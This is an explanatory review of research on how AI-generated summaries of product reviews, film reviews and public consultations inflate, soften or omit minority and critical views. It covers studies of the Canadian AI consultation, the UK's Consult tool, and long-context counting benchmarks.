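Researchers can use film reviews to test whether AI summaries get the overall tone right, because Rotten Tomatoes publishes the percentage of critics who liked each film. Its staff also write a short summary of the critics' consensus, which researchers can use as a human standard for comparison. DeYoung and colleagues first published their study in January 2023 and later added GPT-4. They had models summarize each film's reviews, about 27 on average, and used a separate model to score the sentiment of each summary. They then checked how closely these scores followed the percentage of favorable reviews.

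The measure, R-squared, would be 1 if the sentiment scores followed the percentages perfectly and 0 if the two were unrelated. It was 0.808 for GPT-4's summaries, 0.697 for the human summaries, and between 0.158 and 0.611 for the other models' summaries.

GPT-4's lead over the human writers may come partly from the test conditions. Its summaries averaged 133 tokens (words or parts of words) and the human ones 31, so the sentiment model had more text to analyze. The prompt also asked GPT-4 for an "opinionated summary", which may have produced clearer verdicts than a neutral request would. The prompt named the film too, so GPT-4 could have drawn on training data about its reception.

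A second experiment makes this last possibility more plausible. DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and removed the positive reviews 10 percent at a time until none remained, and did the same with the negative reviews. A model that relied on the reviews should have changed the tone of its summaries to match. GPT-4's R-squared fell to 0.457, lower than that of several much smaller models.

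DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized the original summaries, or that removing strongly worded reviews may have made the task harder. A harder task should have affected every model, but only GPT-4's score fell by more than 0.06. The score of QT, which only copies sentences from the reviews, rose from 0.592 to 0.634. These results are consistent with GPT-4 partly remembering how critics had received the real films, although the study did not test this directly.

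When the share of positive reviews rose or fell, the sentiment of the models' summaries moved in the same direction, but generally by too little. In the human summaries, sentiment moved one for one with the share of positive reviews.

A weak response inflates small minorities. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that a model gets the tone right when critics are evenly divided, but moves only 0.6 points for each point of change in the reviews:

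positive share implied by the summary = 50 + 0.6 × (actual positive share − 50)

If 95 percent of critics liked a film, its summary would read as though 77 percent did. The 5 percent who disliked it would seem like 23 percent, more than four times their true share. If 60 percent liked the film, the summary would read as though 56 percent did, and the 40 percent who disliked it would seem like 44 percent. The error is therefore largest when opinions are most lopsided, which is common for popular products.

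The example assumes that the model's default tone is an even split. If the default were 80 percent positive, a 5 percent minority of critics would still grow to 11 percent in the summary, but a 30 percent minority would shrink to 26 percent. A weak response pulls every summary toward the model's default, so it overstates complaints only when the reviews are more positive than that default.

Individual summaries can also differ from the average. DeYoung and colleagues found that models tended to jump between high and low sentiment and missed smaller changes in between. A summary that jumped to high sentiment might leave out negative opinions of a film entirely. Shuffling the same reviews also changed the sentiment of the summaries, though less for GPT-4 than for most other models.

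These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that most models under-covered a negative minority. A summary's tone can exaggerate how many people were unhappy even when the summary leaves out much of what they were unhappy about. The earlier headphone summary, for example, sounded evenly divided but still under-covered the negative reviewers.

Summaries of single reviews also tend to be more neutral than the reviews themselves. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found the shift from positive to neutral described earlier by having models summarize 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews one at a time. For GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models, summaries that turned a negative review neutral were about half as common as those that turned a positive one neutral.

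This shift is poor evidence that the models favored complaints by weakening praise more than criticism. The comparison uses shares of all the summaries, and a typical sample of Amazon reviews contains far more positive reviews than negative ones. If positive reviews outnumbered negative ones by more than about two and a half to one, each negative review was more likely than each positive one to be summarized as neutral.

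### Has anyone repeated these tests on current models?

Both main studies used models that are now at least two years old. Newer research addresses some of the same questions but does not repeat either experiment on current models.

A 2025 study by Li and colleagues comes closest to repeating the Amazon test. They tuned three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) for fairness. Before tuning, the models' Coverage Parity scores on Amazon reviews were between 0.019 and 0.028, similar to or slightly worse than the earlier results. However, these models also date from 2024, and Coverage Parity measures the size of a skew but not its direction.

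Aghaebe and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, on film reviews from the same Rotten Tomatoes collection that DeYoung and colleagues used. They compared ways of combining the reviews but did not test how a summary changes when the ratio of praise to criticism changes. GPT-5's summaries may track that ratio better than GPT-4's did, but its reasonable summaries of the original reviews don't show this, especially if its training data covered the films.

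GPT-5 also wrote the summaries of Amazon and TripAdvisor reviews in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*. The paper says models tend to give majority views too much weight, but its experiments do not measure this. Its prompts also asked for both strengths and weaknesses, which can lead a model to include complaints even when they are rare. The summaries would therefore be weak evidence of how much space GPT-5 gives complaints by default.

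One result from a newer model suggests that complaints can carry too much weight, though in a different task. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), GPT-4.1 read survey comments from sports fans and predicted how each fan had rated the experience. Its prediction was more than one point off for 31 percent of 9,961 comments, and errors were more common when comments mentioned certain operational problems. Vivid negative details lowered the model's predictions more than they lowered the fans' own ratings. One fan, for example, wrote sarcastically about the lines for food but still rated the experience a 10.

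The comments did not show how much those problems mattered to the fans, so a human reader might make the same mistake. A model that misjudges one person's satisfaction also will not necessarily misstate how many people complained. But if a summarizer takes a satisfied customer's complaint to mean the customer is dissatisfied, it could overestimate the number of unhappy customers.

No published study appears to have tested whether current models exaggerate complaints that only 1 or 2 percent of reviewers make. Such a test would need hundreds of reviews per product and a count of how many reviewers made each complaint. Wayfair's public dataset provides much of this material. It covers 92,000 products with 100 to 300 reviews each, and includes the final summaries and the aspects and sentiments that Wayfair's system found in each review. Researchers could check a sample of those labels by hand,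 compare phrases such as "some find it a bit loud" with the number of customers who complained, and then have a current model summarize the same reviews.

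## Do AI summaries of public consultations leave out minority views?

Leaving out a rare view can do more harm in a summary of a public consultation than in a summary of product reviews, even if the summary gets the proportions right. Shoppers mostly want to know what usually goes wrong with a product, but officials also need to hear about problems that only a few people noticed. A single response can reveal that a proposed rule would close a rural clinic or conflict with another law.

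Most of the research finds that summaries reflect unusual or critical responses less well than others. But the two main studies measure how closely a summary matches each response, not whether it represents each view in proportion to how common it is.

### Do people with unusual opinions see themselves in the summary?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset of 3,000 opinions from people in the US, with 300 people answering each of ten questions. Five questions asked for a position on an issue such as tariffs or refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed the person's life. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

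Another 4,500 people then judged the summaries, with six people rating each one. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it.

The researchers used four-fifths of these judgments to train a small judge model, which reads an opinion and a summary and predicts the ratings. On the remaining fifth, its predictions correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, but the best general-purpose model reached about 0.20. GPT-5 came closer to the judge model after seeing five example judgments. Its correlation for how well a summary represented an opinion was 0.42, against 0.50 for the judge model. The researchers then used the judge model to score summaries by 18 models, whose overall averages ranged from 0.550 to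 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the comparison of self-described minorities mentioned earlier, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI in people's lives. Participants counted as a minority if they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. This group scored lower for representation than everyone else, by about 0.02 on the AI question and up to 0.08 on the tariff question.

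The researchers also looked for statistical outliers. They converted each opinion into a numerical representation of its meaning, grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions into eight topics, and searched each group for opinions far from their neighbors. On tariffs, they took the most isolated 10 percent of each stance group. Outliers scored an average of 0.03 lower than other opinions on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Across all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036, and it was similar for every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

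The scale makes these gaps look smaller than they are. The researchers rescaled the five-point ratings to fit a second task, in which people compared two summaries, so a rating of 1 became 0.25 and a rating of 5 became 0.75. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two-thirds of a point on the original scale, and a gap of 0.02 is about a sixth of a point. The widest gap is slightly larger than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

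These results come from the latest version of the study. The abstract of the first version, from October 2025, also reported that the order of the opinions affected the summaries. In the latest version, tests on two models show no consistent effect of order, although the introduction still mentions an effect.

### Which minorities did the experiment find?

Fewer than 10 percent of the people who met at least one of the two definitions met both. By a rough calculation from the published overlap figures, about 110 people on tariffs and 200 on AI described themselves as a minority. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would overlap by 6 or 7 percent by chance, so whether people were outliers had little to do with whether they described themselves as a minority.

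Neither definition identifies views that few people hold. Participants who described themselves as a minority were guessing what the rest of the country thought. One wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and needed more data, as did many others. The outliers were often unusual in their reasons or experiences rather than their positions. One used AI to help ferment kombucha, and another thought tariffs would restart conversations about race. A summary of 1,000 opinions could leave out the kombucha example and still be good by most standards.

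The researchers searched for outliers within each stance, so someone with a rare position on tariffs would not count as an outlier if they gave the usual reasons for it. The researchers knew who expected tariffs to help and who expected them to hurt, but used this information only to sort the opinions. Comparing how well the summaries represented the smaller and larger groups would have been a more direct test of whether minority views were left out.

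The judge model could also have produced some of the gap. Random errors would mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions, but a consistent tendency to underrate vague or unusual opinions would not. The researchers note that self-described minorities often wrote with less confidence or clarity. A judge trained on 3,600 judgments might give such opinions low scores whatever the summary said, and the random control can't detect this because random groups contain few of them. The judge was also less accurate on two questions outside its training data, where its rank correlation with people's ratings of representation fell from 0.47 to 0.20.

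The study doesn't test stated frequencies either. It prompted the models to use percentages for any statistics, so a summary could have given a figure for each view, but none of the four ratings checked whether such figures were correct. A summary that put a rare view's support at 30 percent could have satisfied the people who held that view while misleading other readers.

### What happened to critics in Canada's AI consultation?

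In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) examined summaries that the Canadian government published of a consultation on its national AI strategy. The consultation drew over 64,600 answers from 11,383 people. The department in charge used several language models to classify the answers, and staff reviewed the results at several stages before publication.

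Mahajan analyzed responses on two subjects, education and public trust, each with an official six-sentence summary. Mahajan removed responses that were very short, in French, duplicated or off-topic, which left 5,253. These came from about 2,860 people, since 2,392 had responded on both subjects. The audit can't show how well the summaries represented people who wrote in French.

The coverage score in this audit depends on the single closest sentence:

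coverage of a response = highest cosine similarity between the response and any of the six summary sentences

Cosine similarity compares the numerical representations of two texts and is higher when their meanings are closer. Li and colleagues' measure averages over all of a summary's sentences, but here one sentence that matches well is enough.

For comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The official education summary had an average coverage of 0.514, 9.1 percent lower than the 0.565 for the random draws. The trust summary had an average coverage of 0.533, 8.0 percent lower than the 0.579 for the random draws.

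An official summary did worse than six random responses, but the comparison favors the random responses. They share the vocabulary and tone of the other participants, while the official summaries use policy language. Each response also combines answers to as many as three questions, so it can match more of what other people wrote than a single sentence can. Mahajan describes a version of the official summary rewritten in a normalized style, which could have tested the effect of wording, but the main results don't include it.

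The shortfall is also less certain than Mahajan's p-value of under 0.001 suggests. Both official scores are about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random scores follow a normal distribution, about 2 in 100 draws would score that low or lower.

Another measure in the audit, the Wasserstein distance, comes closer to testing proportions. It is based on the least movement needed to turn the spread of responses into the spread of summary sentences, with each sentence representing a sixth of the responses. A summary that devoted four of its six sentences to a small group would therefore score badly. The official summaries scored only slightly worse than the random draws, at 0.706 against 0.671 for education and 0.684 against 0.665 for trust (lower is better). The difference for trust is smaller than one standard deviation of the random draws.

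### How much does the exclusion rate mean?

Mahajan classifies a response as excluded if its coverage falls below a cutoff:

cutoff = average coverage − one standard deviation

By this rule, the education summary excluded 16.9 percent of responses and the trust summary excluded 15.3 percent. These totals are poor measures of how well either summary covered the responses, because about 16 percent of any normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation below the average. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage equally, the cutoff would rise too, and the same responses would still count as excluded. When Mahajan moved the cutoff to half a standard deviation below the average, the education figure rose to 31.8 percent, close to the 31 percent expected from a normal distribution.

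Knowing which responses fell below the cutoff is more informative. Mahajan grouped similar responses into clusters and used GPT-4o-mini to name each cluster from ten typical examples. The table shows nine of the sixteen clusters.

| Cluster | Subject | Share of responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 7% | 88% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 7% | 79% |
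| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 9% | 50% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 16% | 40% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 12% | 35% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 12% | 33% |
| Skepticism towards AI in education | Education | 12% | 1% |
| Workforce skills for the digital economy | Education | 13% | 0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 18% | 0% |

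In four of the six clusters with high exclusion rates, the responses criticize or reject AI. The cutoff can't explain this, because it largely determines how many responses fall below it but not which ones. The same clusters had high exclusion rates when Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models for representing meaning.

However, criticism of AI doesn't fully explain which responses the summaries excluded. The cluster that was skeptical of AI in education had almost full coverage. A second skeptical cluster, with 415 responses about whether AI is trustworthy, must also have had high coverage. Subtracting the excluded responses in clusters with published rates from the total leaves only about ten for this cluster and one other, so its exclusion rate was at most about 3 percent. Yet half the responses in the cluster about transparency and regulation counted as excluded, although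 its name suggests constructive proposals. Skeptics who discussed classrooms or trustworthiness may have used terms closer to those in the summaries than people who rejected the whole project did.

Length and style affected coverage too. Mahajan estimates that being among the shortest fifth of responses lowered coverage by about 0.04. Forceful wording, such as "must" or "essential", raised it by about 0.02, although Mahajan lists direct language as a disadvantage in the discussion section. A blunt sentence or two about not trusting the government could therefore score low partly because it was short.

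People excluded on one subject were often excluded on the other. Of the 2,392 people who responded on both, 154 fell below both cutoffs, about three times as many as expected by chance. Mahajan takes this as evidence that exclusion depends partly on the person's writing style and outlook. Outlook alone could explain the overlap, since someone who rejects AI in schools will probably reject it elsewhere.

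### Did the critics get less than their share?

Low coverage doesn't by itself mean that a summary misstates how common each view is. Under Proportional Representation, a view held by 2 percent of respondents would get about an eighth of a sentence in a six-sentence summary. A summary that left it out would be close to proportional, but the people who held it would probably have low coverage.

This is only a partial defense, because the Canadian critics were numerous. The clusters whose names express skepticism, criticism, opposition, distrust or rejection make up 35 percent of the education responses and 34 percent of the trust responses. A proportional summary would give them about two of its six sentences.

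According to Mahajan's brief descriptions, the official education summary has one sentence about job displacement and cognitive dependency. The trust summary has one about strong skepticism and strict regulation, and another about bias, privacy and job displacement. By this count, critics got about half their share of space in the education summary and about their full share in the trust summary. The count is approximate because supporters of AI also worry about jobs and privacy, and a cluster's name may not fit every response in it.

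The trust summary could therefore give critics a fair amount of space while 88 percent of one critical cluster counted as excluded. Officials who read a sentence about strong skepticism learn that many people are hostile to AI, but they may not learn most of the reasons. Mahajan acknowledges that coverage can't distinguish this kind of generalization from exclusion, and treats low coverage as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions concerns about job displacement, that person's response may score low even though the summary includes the point.

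The wording of that example also shows how a summary can keep a criticism but weaken it. Mahajan used GPT-4o-mini to compare each sentence of the education summary with the stance of the responses closest to it. The model classified four of the six sentences as softening that stance or making it more abstract, and one other as reversing it. That sentence described critical thinking as a higher priority than narrow technical training, while the people who wrote the closest responses wanted the humanities to replace training focused on AI. The model's repeated classifications of the trust summary were too inconsistent for Mahajan to use.

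The evidence is weaker for Mahajan's strongest accusation, that the pattern of shared phrases is "inconsistent with good-faith compression". About four-fifths of the key phrases in the summaries also appeared in the responses, but only 13 percent of the participants' phrases on education and 18 percent of those on trust appeared in the summaries. Any short, accurate summary would show the same pattern, because six sentences can't contain more than 2,200 different phrases.

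The audit also can't show that AI caused the imbalance. Mahajan attributes it to the way language models summarize, but the audit had no human-written summary of the same responses for comparison. Language models classified the responses, and the department used the results in drafting its report. The models could have misclassified critical responses, or the people drafting the report could have preferred milder wording.

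### Does the author's identity change the summary?

A model might also treat the same opinion differently depending on who holds it. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, a 2025 workshop study from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tests this on 10,000 public comments about US federal policy. Models summarized the comments without personal details, then again with varied labels for the author's age, gender, education, politics and location. Only the labels changed, so any difference beyond random variation between runs should come from them.

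The researchers report that models used gendered phrases such as "She urges" only for women, replaced some strong terms with weaker ones, and changed the framing depending on the author's political affiliation. On an index where 1 means the labels make no difference, the models averaged below 0.5.

The researchers interpret this score to mean that citizens' voices get less than half of equal representation. That doesn't follow, because a pronoun or synonym can change without the summary losing any of the argument. They also conclude that models favor professional writing, but changing the labels can't show this because the writing stayed the same.

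The results are more useful as a warning about what information agencies give the models. If a model repeatedly weakens one group's comments, its summary of thousands of comments could understate that group's concerns even if the model counted every comment. Agencies could avoid the effect of explicit labels by removing personal details before summarizing, but a comment's text can still reveal who wrote it.

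### Can a count of themes lose rare views?

The UK's Consult tool, by contrast, counts themes and leaves the interpretation to officials. *Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of how the tool works, describes its output as an initial indication of the themes in the responses. Around 500 public consultations take place each year, and analyzing them costs an estimated £20 million, according to the government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

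The Incubator for AI tested Consult in a live Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool proposed themes for each question, and four policy experts revised them. Consult then assigned themes to every response, and six reviewers corrected its choices. They left the assigned themes unchanged for 60 percent of responses.

The published counts for one question let readers compare errors on common and rare themes. The evaluation labels the ten themes A to J.

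| Themes | Consult's count | Count after review | Consult's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | +27% |
| B | 277 | 329 | −16% |
| C | 109 | 142 | −23% |
| D to G combined | 223 | 264 | −16% |
| H to J combined (the rarest) | 33 | 43 | −23% |

Consult undercounted the rarest themes, but it undercounted theme C, the third most common, by the same percentage. Its main error was to assign theme A too often. These figures don't show a particular bias against rare themes, although the numbers are small and come from one question. The reviewers again saw Consult's choices first, so they may have missed some of its errors.

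The evaluation describes Consult's rankings as near-identical to the reviewers'. For this question, Consult ranked A first and B second, and the reviewers reversed them. On four of the other five questions, one theme's position differed by four or five places between Consult's ranking and the reviewers'.

A bigger problem for minority views is that Consult can count only the themes on its list. It had an "Other" label for reasons that no theme covered, but used it 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. The reviewers added it to 14 percent of responses. In about a third of these, they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had missed a reason that the reviewer could see.

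Reviewers used "Other" for views missing from the list of themes, but also for generally negative responses, and sometimes by mistake when a suitable theme already existed. When they looked at the "Other" responses again, they often found that Consult's original, longer list of themes had covered them. Some rare views were therefore lost when Consult and the experts shortened the list, before Consult started counting. Keeping more of the original themes could prevent some of this loss, but officials would have a longer list to read.

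### Would the official accuracy scores reveal a missing minority?

Consult's main accuracy measure is the F1 score, which falls when the tool misses a theme that reviewers chose or adds one they rejected. The Incubator for AI calculates the score for each response and averages the results. Consult scored 0.76 out of 1 in the Scottish consultation.

Consult did better on a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that it sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours, for £240. Measured by F1 score, Consult agreed with each of two groups of experts (0.79 and 0.82) more closely than the groups agreed with each other (0.74).

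The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83 percent of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. This comparison exaggerates the tool's advantage because Consult had two chances to match a group, while each group had only one. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison.

A high F1 score could hide the loss of a minority view. In the Scottish question above, reviewers assigned the rarest theme only ten times out of 1,028 assignments. If Consult had never detected that theme, its average score would barely have changed, but its count of people who raised the theme would have been zero. An evaluation could reveal this by reporting missed and wrongly added responses for each theme.

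Checks on small samples have a similar weakness. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* describes a check that compared the tool's themes and sentiment with human judgments on a sample of responses. If one respondent in 1,000 holds a view, a sample of 1,000 responses will contain about one example, which is too few to test whether the tool recognizes that view.

The UK government says that the water review team also reviewed stakeholders' responses manually and in detail. An unusual point from one of these stakeholders could therefore still have reached officials, even if Consult had no theme for it. The Scottish reviewers checked every response but wanted to check only some in the future. That would save time, but checking every response is how they found most of the reasons that Consult had missed.

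## Why are some rare views inflated and others dropped?

Amazon's summaries included complaints from under 1 percent of raters, while summaries of public consultations represented unusual and hostile responses poorly. Several features of how models summarize text could cause one of these results, and some could cause both. Researchers have directly tested only a few of these features, and seldom on large sets of opinions.

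### One line for each theme

Suppose 1,000 people comment on plans for a park. Six hundred ask for more trees, and ten worry about dogs. If a model lists six themes and gives each a line of the same length, the worry about dogs gets a sixth of the summary, about 17 times its proportional share. The request for trees also gets a sixth, which is less than a third of its proportional share.

Removing repetition is much of what a summary is for, but it also removes the evidence of how common each view is. If a model then gives every theme equal space, rare views take up a larger share of the summary than they did of the comments. Nobody seems to have measured how often models do this.

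Removing repetition can also delete a view. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example of three messages about train tickets. Two ask how to book, and the third asks to cancel a ticket and get a refund. The summary is "Questions about booking train tickets", which leaves out the third message's request. A summary could omit the worry about dogs in the same way, by grouping it with other comments under a line about the park's design.

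A rare view can therefore get too much space or none, depending on whether the model lists it separately. Models differ in how they separate views, as shown by the widely varying numbers of themes they found in the food-assistance comments.

### A place for the drawback

Many summaries list both good and bad points. If the format always includes a drawback, a product that 1 percent of buyers criticize can get the same critical sentence as one that 30 percent criticize.

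Models may learn this habit from their training examples. The model in *Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* was trained on human-written lists of pros and cons. Some of the cons came from only a few customers, and the training process had trouble finding the matching reviews among the many others. The model therefore learned to predict such phrases from the preceding words in the summary instead of from the reviews. This could plausibly explain why a summary says "some users complain" without support from the reviews, but the evidence is an error analysis of a 2021 system, not an experiment on a current model.

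Instructions, such as a request for strengths and weaknesses, may have the same effect. This is an inference, because no published study appears to have summarized the same reviews with and without such a request. It also fits one of the Amazon cases badly. A request for weaknesses should bring out common complaints, yet the backpack's summary omitted a complaint about its straps that over 900 reviewers had made.

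### Negative, vivid and distinctive opinions

AI summaries of news tend to be less negative than the original articles, which suggests that models don't favor negative content in general. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, compared 13,777 US articles with summaries from the AI tools in three web browsers.

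| Tone | Articles with this tone whose summaries reduced it | Articles without it whose summaries added it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 35% | 9% |
| Anger | 56% | 2% |
| Fear | 21% | 12% |

Fear came closest to an exception, especially in Perplexity's Comet browser, where the two figures were 17 and 14 percent. Some of these changes may be measurement error, because a classifier that misjudges an article may score a faithful summary of it differently. Each summary covered a single article, so the audit shows how models change tone, not which of many opinions they select.

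Summaries of news interviews aren't clearly biased toward negativity either. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, between 7 and 9 percent of them turned neutral material negative, and slightly more turned negative material neutral.

Vividness is harder to test because people and models may disagree about what stands out. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites earlier research in which what models treated as important matched human judgments only weakly. The experiment with sports-fan comments showed that a vivid complaint can mislead a model about one person's satisfaction, but it didn't involve choosing among many people's opinions.

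Distinctive wording might help a view survive summarization. *Memory Contagion* (2026), which examines how biases spread through the summarized memories of AI agents, suggests that summarizing weakens features spread across a whole text, such as its length, while specific phrases attached to a main claim, such as "studies show", survive and become more concentrated. By this reasoning, a summary would be more likely to keep "the hinge snapped" than a general mood of mild disappointment. The evidence is thin, because the 47 percent increase the paper reports comes from a single preliminary run, and in 15 runs the bias associated with such phrases did not spread at all.

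In the consultation research, by contrast, highly distinctive opinions, like that of the person who used AI to ferment kombucha, scored lower for representation than others. In the Canadian audit, Mahajan found that the responses least like others in their cluster tended to have lower coverage. In one analysis, coverage fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for each standard deviation of distance from the cluster's center. In another, which compared the most distant 40 percent of responses with the rest, the difference was only 0.01 or less. Some link is almost inevitable, since a response unlike its neighbors is also likely to be unlike any of six general sentences.

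### Does hesitant wording make an opinion easier to miss?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that models overlook self-described minorities partly because these people write with less confidence or clarity. The paper bases this explanation on examples and does not test it by rewriting the same opinion in firmer language.

Mahajan's estimates don't support the claim about confidence. After Mahajan adjusted for other features of the text, responses with hedging language had slightly higher coverage than those without it, by 0.003 on education and 0.014 on public trust. Mahajan suggests that policy summaries use cautious language too.

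Lack of content may explain both results better than lack of confidence. The hesitant comment "I'm not sure this would work on farms without broadband" gives a summarizer something specific to report, while the confident "I just don't like where this is going" gives it very little. Short responses had lower coverage in the Canadian audit, which fits this explanation, but no experiment has separated the effects of hesitation and vagueness.

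### Position in the input

Models sometimes use material in the middle of a long input less than material near the beginning or end. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, looked for this in summaries of European Parliament debates. All five models they tested systematically left out speeches from the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help.

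The bias shrank significantly when the models first summarized each speech separately under headings such as position and proposal, then combined the results. The speeches were the same in both conditions, so a lack of substance in the middle of the debates can't fully explain the omissions. A speech's place in the debate is therefore one of the better-tested causes.

Yet the deliberation study found no consistent effect of position when GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarized 500 or 1,000 opinions. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. A parliamentary summary has to credit a particular speaker, so nobody else's speech can substitute for one the model overlooked. In a set of 1,000 opinions, a person whose comment was overlooked can still score well if someone elsewhere in the list made the same point.

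If a model overlooks part of its input, position matters most for the rarest views. Suppose a model ignored the middle half of a randomly ordered input. It would have a one-in-two chance of missing a view that only one person expressed, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing a view that 20 people expressed. An average over all opinions could easily hide this loss, because most opinions have near-duplicates. The order could also favor a rare view, for example if a shop listed the reviews with the most "helpful" votes first and one of them described an unusual fault.

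### Can models count opinions in a long text?

A model that kept an accurate tally could correct for most of these effects. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can keep such a tally. It joins hundreds or thousands of short texts, such as app reviews and headlines, into one long input and asks, for example, how many belong to a given category. Each text is easy to classify, so the difficulty is in combining the results.

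Scores fall as the input grows. With 8,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 86. With 128,000 tokens, somewhat longer than the first Harry Potter book, they scored 62 and 46. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category beside each text, the four models they tested improved by only 1 to 11 points. The models could mostly categorize the texts, but struggled to find the relevant ones and add them up.

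Newer models have the same weakness. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on newly generated Oolong-style questions. Its score fell from 72 percent at 10,000 tokens to 48 percent at 320,000, where guessing would earn 16 percent. On a benchmark that mostly requires finding particular items, it scored 95 percent at both lengths. With only 30 Oolong-style questions per length, the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

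*LCM* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 20 on the longest Oolong inputs, which reached a million tokens. Across all lengths, the same model averaged 70 to 75 when it ran inside agent software that managed the long input for it, and about 46 without that help. The weakness therefore occurs mainly when a model reads everything in one pass. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 and may do better.

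These scores exaggerate the problem for summaries. Some models lost points because they refused to answer or ran out of room while reasoning, which need not happen when they write a paragraph. GPT-5.2, for instance, attempted only 32 percent of the questions at 256,000 tokens. The scoring is also strict:

score for a numerical answer = 0.75^(size of the error)

On Oolong, if the true count is 600, an answer of 610 earns less than 6 percent of the credit, although a summary with the same error would mislead nobody. A model could therefore score badly on Oolong and still identify roughly what most people think.

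*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge closer to what a summary needs, using multiple-choice questions about complete online discussions, typically about 73,000 tokens long. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 79 percent of questions about the meaning of a single comment, but 53 percent of questions about how positions or roles were distributed across part of the discussion. The best of 18 models reached 56 percent on the distribution questions, where guessing would give 25 percent.

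None of this research shows whether models overcount or undercount rare views. Poor counting could only increase the influence of format, wording and position on the balance of views in a summary. Aghaebe and colleagues make a related distinction between deciding what the collective view is and putting it into words. Summary quality varied less between models when a separate procedure determined the balance of views first.

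### How batches can inflate or delete the same view

When a model summarizes comments in batches, the result also depends on how many mentions a view needs to enter a batch summary. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 comments express a view, and a program divides all the comments at random into 20 batches of 50. Each batch contains one of these comments on average, but some contain several and others none.

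If one mention is enough, the chance that the view enters a given batch summary is

1 − 0.98^50 = 0.64

If the model requires three mentions, the calculation must also exclude batches with one or two:

1 − (0.364 + 0.372 + 0.186) = 0.08

The table gives the same calculation for other base rates.

| Share of people who hold the view | Batch summaries that include it if one mention is enough | Batch summaries that include it if three are needed |
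|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 64% | 8% |
| 10% | over 99% | 89% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of one, the 2 percent view appears in about 13 of the 20 batch summaries, and a view that 60 percent of people hold appears in all 20. A thirtyfold difference in support therefore shrinks to less than twofold in the summaries. If the summaries contain no counts, a model merging them could reasonably describe the rare view as widespread.

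With a threshold of three, the same comments from the same people put the view in one or two summaries. The view will probably disappear if the merging step keeps only points that recur in several summaries.

Batch size and comment order also matter. With five batches of 200, the two chances rise to 98 and 76 percent, so the view would appear in most summaries even under the stricter threshold. If all 20 people wrote on the same day and the program sorted comments by date, they could make up 40 percent of one batch of 50 and be absent from the rest. Very large sets may need several rounds of merging, as *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) describes, and each round applies a threshold again.

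The arithmetic is certain, but it assumes a fixed threshold, and nobody appears to have measured the thresholds that real systems apply to opinions. Sandlund found a similar loss in a simpler task, after training a small model to divide long texts among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. The model's accuracy at finding the most common words in a text fell from 100 percent at 10,000 tokens to 18 percent at 320,000. Sandlund attributes this to the method of combining results, which discarded information and failed as filler words diluted the common ones.

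On the Oolong-style questions, the copies could pass their tallies upward and add them together, and the small model roughly matched GPT-5.4 on texts longer than 40,000 tokens. So working in batches need not distort frequency if each batch's results include the counts.

Repeated summarizing can also introduce other errors. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) compares summaries made in a chain, each from the one before, with summaries of the same length made directly from the original. The chained summaries accumulated more errors, but the comparison covers distorted content in general rather than how common a view seems.

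### A hypothesis that fits both kinds of result

The number of mentions a view needs to get into a batch summary probably varies from view to view. "The balls smell" might be included after a single mention because it is short, specific and obviously a drawback. An argument that three people make in three different ways might be left out because the model may not group the three versions together.

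This suggests that models may inflate a rare view when it is easy to name and fits the kind of summary they are writing, and drop it otherwise. A view that gets its own line takes up about as much space as any other theme, whether five people hold it or 500.

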